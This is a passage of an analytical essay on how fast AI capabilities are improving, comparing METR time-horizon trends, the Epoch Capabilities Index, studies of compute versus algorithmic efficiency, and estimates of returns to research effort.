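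In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. An error in the human times as large as the difference between one person and the next would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if every horizon were too long by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change it. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of such an error, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

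Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an error of this kind. He fitted a model to the results of 26 AI systems on the same 228 tasks, without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. That assumption holds for most task lengths, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time adds almost no difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

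METR estimates a time horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Much of that rise was in the easy stretch of METR's scale, so the scale exaggerates it. Later growth was outside that stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon went from 60 minutes to 320, or 2.4 doublings in nine months. That is a doubling about every 113 days, which is slower than the headline rate of 89 days but still much faster than 196. The speed-up in 2024 therefore looks real but smaller than the headline rate suggests.

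METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is a little over an hour for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 12 hours at 50%. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, plots both in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and notes that this model was slightly above the trend at 50% and on it or slightly below at 80%. Such differences are too small to make much of. Agreement between the two horizons would not be strong confirmation either, because METR (2026) warns that both come from one curve with two adjustable numbers and so are not fully independent.

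*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder set of tests that METR released on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

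### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other main measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), draws on more than three dozen benchmarks. Epoch AI rates only models with scores on at least four of them. Because the benchmarks overlap, models that took only hard tests can be compared with models that took only easy ones, and no single test has to stay useful for the whole period.

The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year after it, according to Epoch AI, which calls this a 90% acceleration. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon, which it dates to October 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record ECI score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a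 year.

The last figure suggests that the 2024 speed-up came from a new method, because ordinary models should have sped up too if everything in AI had started to move faster. Tests without chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out before answering, point the same way. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do on 43 benchmarks when they must answer at once. GPT-5.5 managed questions that take a person about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. So in 2024, as in 2012, a new method arrived and progress was faster wherever the method worked.

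However, Epoch AI's break in the ECI falls in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. A break found by fitting two straight lines to scattered scores can easily be off by a few months, so this mismatch is not a serious objection, though the exact date is unreliable. A more serious problem is that the old rate of 8 points rests on a little over two years of data, some of it poor. The ECI data go back only to December 2021, and Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

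The two measures are only partly independent, because they cover many of the same models and both lean towards tasks that a computer can mark, especially programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several of the four metrics it examined, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. I think the evidence that progress changed speed in 2024 is strong for checkable tasks, where the faster pace has now lasted two years, and quite weak for everything else.

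### What the scale does to the verdict

The ECI rises in a straight line while METR's horizon grows exponentially for largely the same models, and neither is wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, who is sceptical about forecasts based on these measures, gives a conversion of about five ECI points to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 8 points a year the horizon would double every seven and a half months, and at 14 points about every four months. These are close to METR's own slow and fast rates, which is reassuring, but the conversion comes from models that have both scores, so some agreement is expected.

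Suppose a line of models gains exactly 15 points every year and starts with an 80% horizon of 10 minutes. Suppose also that the models take the same exam each year, and that each 15-point gain multiplies their odds of answering a question correctly by nine.

| | ECI | 80% horizon | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 140 | 10 minutes | 10% |
| After one year | 155 | 80 minutes | 50% |
| After two years | 170 | 640 minutes | 90% |
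| After three years | 185 | 5,120 minutes | 99% |

The same models improve steadily on the ECI. Measured in minutes of work, their yearly gains rise from 70 to 560 to 4,480. On the exam, they gain 40 points in each of the first two years and then almost nothing. Any of the three could accurately be reported as the pace of AI progress.

Whether progress on ImageNet sped up or slowed down depends on the scale used. The winner's error rate fell by about 5 percentage points in both 2013 and 2014, which looks steady. But those drops removed 29% of the previous winner's errors in 2013 and 43% in 2014, which looks like an acceleration. In 2015, the error rate fell by fewer points than in either earlier year, but by a larger share.

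The percentage score is the easiest scale to reject, because it has to flatten near 100% however good the models become. The choice between the other scales depends on what the forecaster wants to know. The horizon is the right one for estimating when AI can do a month's work unaided. Davidson counts progress in percentages, which requires a scale on which equal percentage increases are equal steps, such as doublings of the horizon. On that scale, exponential growth is a constant pace, and progress speeds up only if the doubling time shortens. In its March 2025 paper, METR compared an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which speeds up until it becomes infinite at a finite date. The exponential fitted the data much better than either.

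A smooth change of scale can make a gradual acceleration disappear, but it cannot create or remove a sudden change in slope. If the yearly gain nearly doubles within a few months on one scale, progress speeds up suddenly on every smooth scale, though by different amounts. It therefore matters whether 2024 was a sudden break or part of a gradual acceleration. The data do not settle this very firmly, because only a handful of models set records each year, but the ECI has risen in a straight line since then, which favours a break.

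### A second speed-up in 2025 and 2026?

Anthropic's AI progress may have sped up again. The company let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main results. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the figure was 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The comparison period already includes most of the fast years after April 2024, so this would be a second acceleration.

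Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR also cautioned that the tasks in the index are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

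Released models, however, have improved at a steady 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, which is inconsistent with a doubling of their pace. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's gain to catching up, since a company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier does. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that one could read the public models as showing a single step up at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, since adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

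Both could be right if unreleased models have pulled ahead of released ones. But then the evidence for a second speed-up comes from one company's index, over a single year, on models that nobody outside the company can test. It deserves much less weight than the evidence for the 2024 change, which appears in public scores for several companies.

AI systems do worse on real work than their benchmark scores suggest. Naam calculates that systems inside OpenAI are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and those inside Google on tasks of about nine. Converting ECI scores to METR's scale predicts horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. These findings concern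 the level of ability, which can be far lower than the benchmarks imply even if the pace of improvement is the same, just as a constant error in human times doesn't change METR's doubling time.

The best evidence on the pace of improvement at real work is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks. From March to October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The gains were almost equal in percentage points, but the odds of success rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. These seven months of data can show that the agents improved quickly, but there are no data from an earlier period of similar length to show whether they improved faster than before.

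## How much of the improvement came from compute, and how much from better algorithms?

Counted in doublings, roughly 60% of the improvement in language models between 2012 and 2023 came from growth in training compute, and roughly 40% came from better algorithms. But much of that 40% would not have appeared if compute had stayed at its 2012 level, because the most important algorithmic advance of the period saves far more compute in a large training run than in a small one.

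The algorithms' share of the improvement is a rough guide to how much the surge of people could have contributed by finding better algorithms. Their total contribution could be larger, because researchers also worked out how to run one training job on thousands of chips, and that gain is counted under compute.

### Holding performance fixed

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute it took to reach the same level of performance in different years. Suppose the best training method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach a certain score in one year, and only 50 units five years later. Algorithmic efficiency has risen 20-fold. If the largest training run grew from 1,000 units to 100,000 over the same five years, matching it with the old method would take 2 million units. Researchers call this figure *effective compute*. In this example it grew 2,000-fold, 100-fold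 from compute and 20-fold from algorithms.

The gains from compute and algorithms multiply, so their shares can be calculated by counting doublings, which add. Compute's factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings and algorithms' factor of 20 is 4.3, so compute supplied 61% of the 11 doublings and algorithms 39%. These are also their shares of the improvement in capability if each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount to the score. Scores on combined indexes such as the ECI rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

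Retraining old systems at many sizes is expensive, so most studies estimate how much a system should have improved from extra compute alone and credit the rest to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of a country's economic growth that economists can't trace to more workers or machines and therefore attribute to technology. The remainder also includes the effects of anything the studies didn't measure, such as better training data, and any error in the estimates of compute.

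### Image recognition

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracks the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance, 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. That compute fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law (the tendency of chips to double their number of transistors about every two years) would have cut the cost of a computation 11-fold, so better algorithms reduced the cost of reaching AlexNet's performance more than better chips did.

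Hernandez and Brown contrast this with how computer scientists judge a sorting program, which is by how quickly the computation it needs grows as the list gets longer. One program can be better for short lists and another for long ones. A single figure for a single accuracy level leaves that information out.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found a shorter halving time of nine months, with a wide interval of 4 to 25 months. They divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages how much each factor adds when it is included first and when it is included last. By this measure, algorithms mattered about as much as compute.

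They also showed how much the answer depends on the chosen level of performance. The table gives the halving time for several levels of top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs that a program labels correctly on its first guess. AlexNet reached about 63%.

| Top-1 accuracy | Time for the compute needed to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
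| 88% | 0.7 months |

Algorithmic progress looks more than ten times as fast at the strictest level as at the easiest, probably because older recipes eventually gain little from more compute. If they can barely reach 88% with any amount of compute, the first recipe that reaches it comfortably looks like an enormous advance. Even at the easiest level, the figure of 7.7 months is about half of Hernandez and Brown's 16, although both describe roughly AlexNet's level.

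### Language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Performance here means how well the model predicts the next word of a text. They collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. To these they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the resources used in training, with added terms for improving algorithms.

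People commonly quote a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold from this work, while the compute used to train language models grew about 10 million-fold. These factors are 14.4 and 23.3 doublings, so algorithms supplied 38% of the doublings and compute 62%.

The 38% is approximate. If the halving time were eight months for the full eleven years, the gain would be about 90,000-fold and algorithms' share 42%. With a halving time of 14 months, the gain would be about 700-fold and the share 29%, and with five months, about 90 million-fold and 53%. Ho and colleagues concluded that compute contributed more than algorithms, which holds across most of that range but not at five months.

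### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this gain by training models with and without the main inventions of the period. In small training runs, they accounted for less than a 100-fold gain.

The largest change in those years was the switch from LSTM (long short-term memory) networks to Transformers. The LSTM, the standard network for language before 2017, reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal memory as it goes. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can compare all the words in a passage with one another at once. Nearly all of today's leading language models are Transformers.

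Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, in which they removed one improvement at a time from a working model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They tested components such as the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers during training and the way the network represents word order. Most of these improvements saved less than half the compute.

The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but in a small run it was only 7.9 times as efficient. For three improvements they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from other studies: a factor of 2 for networks that use only some of their parts for each word, 3 for better training data and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into pieces. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a factor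 of 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

L − 1.9 = a · C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that even the best possible model would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The rest of the loss is avoidable, and α describes how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues found an α of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

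That difference compounds. Ten times the compute removes 19% of the Transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of the LSTM's, so an LSTM needs about 24 times the compute to improve as much as a Transformer does with ten times. The Transformer's advantage therefore a little more than doubles with each tenfold increase in its training compute.

In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of 77. Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of 60 for the change from LSTM to Transformer, and another study had estimated 20 to 50 for runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP. This rough agreement is some reason to trust the curves fairly far beyond the experiments.

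By contrast, four changes made to the Transformer since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size Gundlach and colleagues tested. When they reversed these changes, α fell only from 0.093 to 0.089.

One other advance depends on scale. A developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a bigger model and more text to train it on. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that the model and the text should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team had gone wrong partly because it tested small models, for which the two rules give similar results. Following the wrong rule wastes more compute as the total grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this waste from the published formulas rather than by training models. They add that nobody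 knows which rule many developers had been following.

The table gives their reconstruction of the total for a typical training run of 2023, which used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| Change | Saving in compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Balancing model size and data (Kaplan to Chinchilla) | 3.7x | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

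The first two rows, the scale-dependent ones, make up 88% of the gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the difference could come from better data, from many small inventions they did not include, or from errors in their curves.

### Did compute produce the algorithmic progress?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that growth in compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most algorithmic progress. Most of the measured savings come from algorithmic changes that save more compute as training runs grow. Because training compute grew steadily, measured algorithmic efficiency would have kept rising even in years with no new algorithms.

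They illustrate this with an imaginary series of Transformers that all use the same recipe, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of the series rises by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but stays constant compared with an ordinary Transformer, because the recipe is always twice as efficient as the ordinary one. Both measurements are correct, so a yearly rate of algorithmic progress means little unless we know which older recipe it uses for comparison.

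The Transformer was still an important invention. Without it, the training runs of 2023 would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to do as well. But it only had to be invented once, and its value then grew for years as companies bought more chips.

Better algorithms gave a 76-fold gain even in small runs, which is 1.9 orders of magnitude. The full gain estimated by Ho and colleagues is 22,000-fold, or 4.3 orders of magnitude, and compute itself grew by 7. Of these 11.3 orders of magnitude, about 62% came from compute regardless of the training recipe, and 17% came from algorithms that help at any scale. The remaining 21% or so required better algorithms and more compute together. The shares are easy to dispute because they depend on how we credit this joint part. If we credit it to algorithms, their share is 38%, and if we credit it to compute, compute's share is 83%. These figures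 are rough because they combine two studies with different methods.

A laboratory with little money, by contrast, seems to have gained more from newer chips than from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have become only 20 times as efficient over the period, while ten years of Moore's law brought a 32-fold improvement.

### How far to trust the small experiments

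The Transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million adjustable numbers, fewer than AlexNet's 60 million. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. The curves fitted to the results begin at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the 3,360-fold figure comes from extending them to a training run more than a million times as large.

Over such a distance, a small error in α makes a large difference. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they kept the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they did not. Scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in every case, so the source of the gain is much more certain than its size.

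The comparison also depends on a single LSTM design, with one layer. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers and got worse results, so they did not deliberately choose a weak baseline. But developers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, while hardly anyone has studied how to scale up an LSTM. Similarly, researchers long believed that stochastic gradient descent, an older training procedure, was much worse for Transformers than Adam, until a study found that the difference was very small with the right settings. A better-tuned LSTM might improve faster with compute, which would shrink the Transformer's estimated advantage.

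Earlier studies disagree on whether a new design changes how quickly a model improves with compute. Several found little difference between designs and attributed the rate of improvement mostly to the data. But a study of speech models found that Transformers improved faster with compute than LSTMs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for text.

The experiments also leave out some kinds of progress. Gundlach and colleagues tested no changes in training data, and some researchers think data accounts for most of the progress in recipes. They tested inventions only up to 2023, so they did not test reasoning models. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as using ten times the compute in the main training run, although these models cost much more to use. The experiments miss inventions that make training more reliable, or make a model follow instructions,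 without reducing the compute needed.

### Did researchers look for methods that suit large runs?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithmic progress favoured large training runs, but they offer another explanation. Growing compute may have led researchers to develop methods that work best at large scale.

They begin with an extreme version of the dependence on compute:

capability = min(A, T) · T

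Suppose capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is the training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A alone to 1,000 changes nothing, because the smaller number is still 100. Raising T alone to 1,000 gives 100,000, and raising both gives 1 million. In this model, better algorithms are useless until there is enough compute to exploit them, and a field with a fixed T would soon stop improving however many researchers it had.

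Cunningham and colleagues then ask why researchers don't already know of designs that would be far better if they had the chips to run them. One answer is that researchers have no reason to look for such designs and no way to check that they work. They look for improvements that will help at the scale they expect to reach. If compute had stopped growing, they might have worked on getting more out of small training runs, as university laboratories partly do now. Economists call this directed technical change, in which inventors concentrate on whatever is most rewarding given the resources available.

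The history of the Kaplan rule fits part of this argument, the claim that researchers can't reliably develop methods for a scale they can't test. A capable team working with small models reached the wrong conclusion about large ones, and a later team with bigger experiments corrected it.

Some evidence also suggests that small runs had more room for improvement than Gundlach and colleagues found. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 predecessor to GPT-3, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5x a year, compared with about 1.5x a year in the small-scale experiments. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but it was still much larger than the models in those experiments. The figure also measures time rather than FLOP, so it may include gains from using the chips better.

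Both explanations fit what happened, and they differ only about what would have happened with less compute. If algorithmic improvements depend on scale because of how neural networks work, slower growth in compute would have slowed algorithmic progress. If researchers were simply looking for improvements that suited the compute they had, they would have found others, and progress would have slowed less. The two are hard to tell apart because the largest training runs never stopped growing for long enough to see what researchers would do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, that because software and compute improved together, a study may credit software with gains that only rising compute made possible.

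### Newer estimates

More recent studies mostly attribute a larger share of the improvement to algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the combined capability scores on which the ECI is based. They first compared models within Meta's LLaMA families, which were trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. Only compute can explain the differences within a family, so the comparison shows how much capability a given increase in compute adds. They then credited algorithms with the rest of the improvement in leading models.

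A model's capability is k times the natural logarithm of its compute, plus a term b for the quality of its recipe. The average k was 0.168 across the LLaMA families, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The leading models' capability rose by 0.55 points a year, so better algorithms accounted for a little over half of the improvement.

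Comparing models with the same recipe improves on earlier work, but the comparison covers only three families. The estimated yearly improvement in algorithms is 4x and 5x for two of them and 20x for the third, LLaMA 3.1. Extra compute seemed to help LLaMA 3.1 less, so the method attributed more of the general progress to algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why that family differed. Their full range is 1x to 50x a year. They also assumed that savings from better algorithms don't depend on scale, because they had too little data to test this.

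Estimates that compare models from different developers can also be biased because, as Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, developers do not choose the size of their training data at random. The usual method divides the yearly improvement at a given amount of data by the benefit of extra data. If developers with weaker recipes compensate by using more data, extra data looks less useful than it is, so the method divides by too small a number and overstates the rate of algorithmic progress. Experiments that vary only the amount of data avoid this problem. Whitfill's first estimate from such a comparison was that the usual method overstates algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine.

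This correction divides the logarithmic growth rate by nine, which turns Ho and colleagues' 2.8x a year into about 1.1x, or a three- to fourfold gain over eleven years. So small a gain is hard to reconcile even with the small-scale experiments, which found a 7.9-fold gain before counting data. Whitfill's own later work also gives a much higher rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year. The direction of the bias is plausible, but its size is too uncertain to use.

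The next table puts these estimates on one scale. It assumes in every case that training compute grew 4.3x a year, or seven orders of magnitude in eleven years.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | 27% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 2.5x | 39% |
| Ho and colleagues, language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 42% |
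| The same, with Whitfill's correction | 1.1x | 7% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 1.5x | 22% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 compute | 2.1x | 34% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, all improvements | 3.5x | 46% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, benchmark scores | 6x | 55% |

Without Whitfill's correction, the share ranges from about a fifth to a little over half, partly because the studies count different things. The older ones measure how well a model predicts text or labels photographs after one training run. The last two rows also include what developers do to the model afterwards, such as training it to reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate of 10x a year for all improvements together, which would raise the share to 61%.

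### An accounting share and a cause

If METR's time horizon depends on effective compute, the 46% in the table is also the share of its growth that we would credit to software. According to a simple model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, this does not imply that the horizon would have grown about half as fast if compute had stopped growing.

In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also take compute. Compute and the horizon have both grown at steady rates. In the model, this implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's. If compute grew half as fast, a horizon that doubles every seven months would eventually double every fourteen. An accounting of the growth could still credit 46% to software, but that 46% would itself depend on compute.

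This follows from the assumption that experiment compute is the only input to new ideas, so hiring more researchers makes no difference in this model. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker acknowledge that the assumption is debatable.

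## Did more researchers bring proportionately more progress?

Algorithmic efficiency has doubled about once for each doubling of staff at the leading AI laboratories. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew far more slowly, so efficiency has doubled more than four times for each doubling of that larger group. By either measure, the yearly rate of improvement has not risen in proportion to the number of staff.

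Each of these answers comes from dividing one growth rate by another, a method that economists have used on many technologies besides AI.

### Eighteen times the researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) treats long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, so dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it gives their productivity. The paper counts researchers by dividing research spending by a researcher's wage, as Matt Clancy explains in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. This gives the number of researchers the whole budget could hire, so money spent on equipment also raises the count.

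The best-known example from Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law. Chip density has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown about 35% a year, but they found that keeping up this pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers. Percentage growth per researcher therefore fell by a factor of about 18.

The same record looks much better when researchers and chip density are both counted in doublings. The research workforce grew 18-fold, which is just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades. Each doubling of researchers came with almost five doublings of density. So ideas can get much harder to find in a field where extra research still brings large gains.

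The evidence from crop research is less clear-cut. Research on raising corn and soybean yields has grown about sixfold since around 1970 if work on fertilisers and pesticides is included, and more than 20-fold if only plant breeding and engineering are counted, yet yields have grown no faster. But Clancy points out that research on cotton and wheat stayed roughly constant for long periods while their yields kept growing at the same rate.

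One objection is that researchers increasingly work on goals the chosen measure misses, such as crops that survive drought. Clancy accepts this but doubts that the shift is large enough to explain the fall in output per researcher. In corn, the share of research aimed at yields would have had to drop by 83% to 95%. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* accepts that each researcher now produces much less, but disputes that this is because ideas are harder to find.

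### The law of motion and the returns to research effort

To estimate the same thing for AI, researchers use a slightly fuller version of the equation that Davidson takes from Charles Jones, who is also one of the four economists behind the Moore's law study. They call it the law of motion:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and R, research effort, replaces the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) is the parallelisation penalty. Doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as the technology advances. In Davidson's version β equals 1 − φ, so it is zero in the headcount reading, where φ is 1.

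Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of the technology, δ · R^λ · A^(−β). More effort raises this rate, and past progress lowers it. Now suppose that efficiency grows at a steady rate g_A and effort at a steady rate g_R. The growth rate of efficiency can stay constant only if the two influences cancel, which means that R^λ grows exactly as fast as A^β. R^λ grows at λ · g_R and A^β grows at β · g_A. Setting these equal and rearranging gives

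r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

The *returns to research effort* are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. On a steady growth path, cumulative effort and yearly effort grow at the same rate, so dividing efficiency's growth rate by either one's growth rate gives the returns.

If r is 1, doubling effort doubles efficiency. If r is 2, doubling effort quadruples efficiency, and if r is 0.5, effort has to quadruple to double efficiency. Moore's law has an r of about 5.

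The value 1 matters for the separate question of what would happen if AI systems did the research themselves. Doubling efficiency would let the same chips do twice as much AI research. If r is above 1, that extra research would more than double efficiency again, and progress would speed up without new chips or people. If r is below 1, each round of research would improve efficiency by less than the last. Most recent estimates come from people interested in this question, so they focus on whether r is above or below 1.

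Even with r above 1, a constant number of human researchers would make slower and slower progress. If λ is 1 and r is 1.07, then β is 0.93, and each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.9 times as long as the one before. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the existing studies of software and AI as showing that, without further feedback such as AI systems helping with research, steady progress has needed more and more effort.

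Dividing growth rates also gives a positive number when researchers made no difference. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) illustrated this problem in *Estimating Idea Production*, using the data that Bloom and colleagues used for the whole US economy. Productivity grew 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort grew 5.15%, so simple division gives an r of 0.27. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted the law of motion to the yearly figures, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that research effort had no effect (λ = 0, p = 0.13). There are good reasons to think research raises productivity, but these data alone are weak evidence for it.

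### Machine-learning benchmarks and chess

Tamay Besiroglu's master's thesis (2020), which Clancy describes, compared the number of different authors publishing on a machine learning topic with scores on standard benchmarks, including 56 in computer vision. The number of authors in computer vision rose about tenfold, but progress did not visibly speed up, so improvement per researcher fell. The same happened in language processing and in machine learning on graphs, which are networks of linked items.

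This counts against the headcount reading but hardly against the doubling reading, which predicts steady progress from steady growth in effort. The benchmarks may also make researchers look less productive than they were, because accuracy gains have to shrink as scores near 100%.

The record for chess is much more detailed. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day from 2013 to 2024. They converted playing strength into efficiency using the rating points a program gains from running faster, so that about 99 points equal one doubling of efficiency. They then fitted the law of motion to 255 measurements, allowing for random fluctuations and for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network.

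Doubling the number of tests in a given month sped up progress by about 31% (λ = 0.39), and each doubling of efficiency already achieved slowed it by about 28% (β = 0.48). These estimates give an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year by its test growth of 23% a year gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. The two estimates differ because Stockfish was improving faster than its long-run rate. With an r of 0.83, tests growing 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish may have exceeded that rate because a project that has only recently begun systematic testing still has many easy improvements to find. Deep learning was also a young field in 2012, so simple division may overstate r for AI as well.

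The chess data show that effort had some effect. A model in which tests made no difference fits significantly worse (p = 0.004) and predicts the last fifth of the data slightly less accurately. But developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case progress would partly cause the effort. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this. A test is also closer to experiment compute than to a researcher, so an r of 0.83 is weak evidence of what hiring more people would achieve.

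### The estimates for AI

No AI field has a record as detailed as Stockfish's. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had only the average rate of progress over a decade, a doubling of efficiency every nine months, which isn't enough to determine both λ and β. They therefore started with deliberately vague assumptions, under which r had a 90% chance of lying between about 0.03 and 37. Updating on the average rate narrowed that range to between 0.8 and 2.4, with a median of 1.44.

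Simple division gives 1.45 for the same data, but that doesn't confirm the estimate, because Erdil and colleagues chose starting assumptions under which effort and efficiency typically both grow steadily. A single average isn't enough to tell whether computer vision was on a steady path or, like Stockfish, still making easy gains.

They measured effort by counting the people who wrote papers that a publications database listed under both computer vision and deep learning. For simple division to give an r of 1.45, that number must have grown about 1.9x a year. It includes computer vision researchers who switched to neural networks, so counting everyone in computer vision would probably have given a higher r.

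They applied the same method to three other kinds of software: reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error; SAT solvers, which work out whether a logical formula can be true; and linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of limits.

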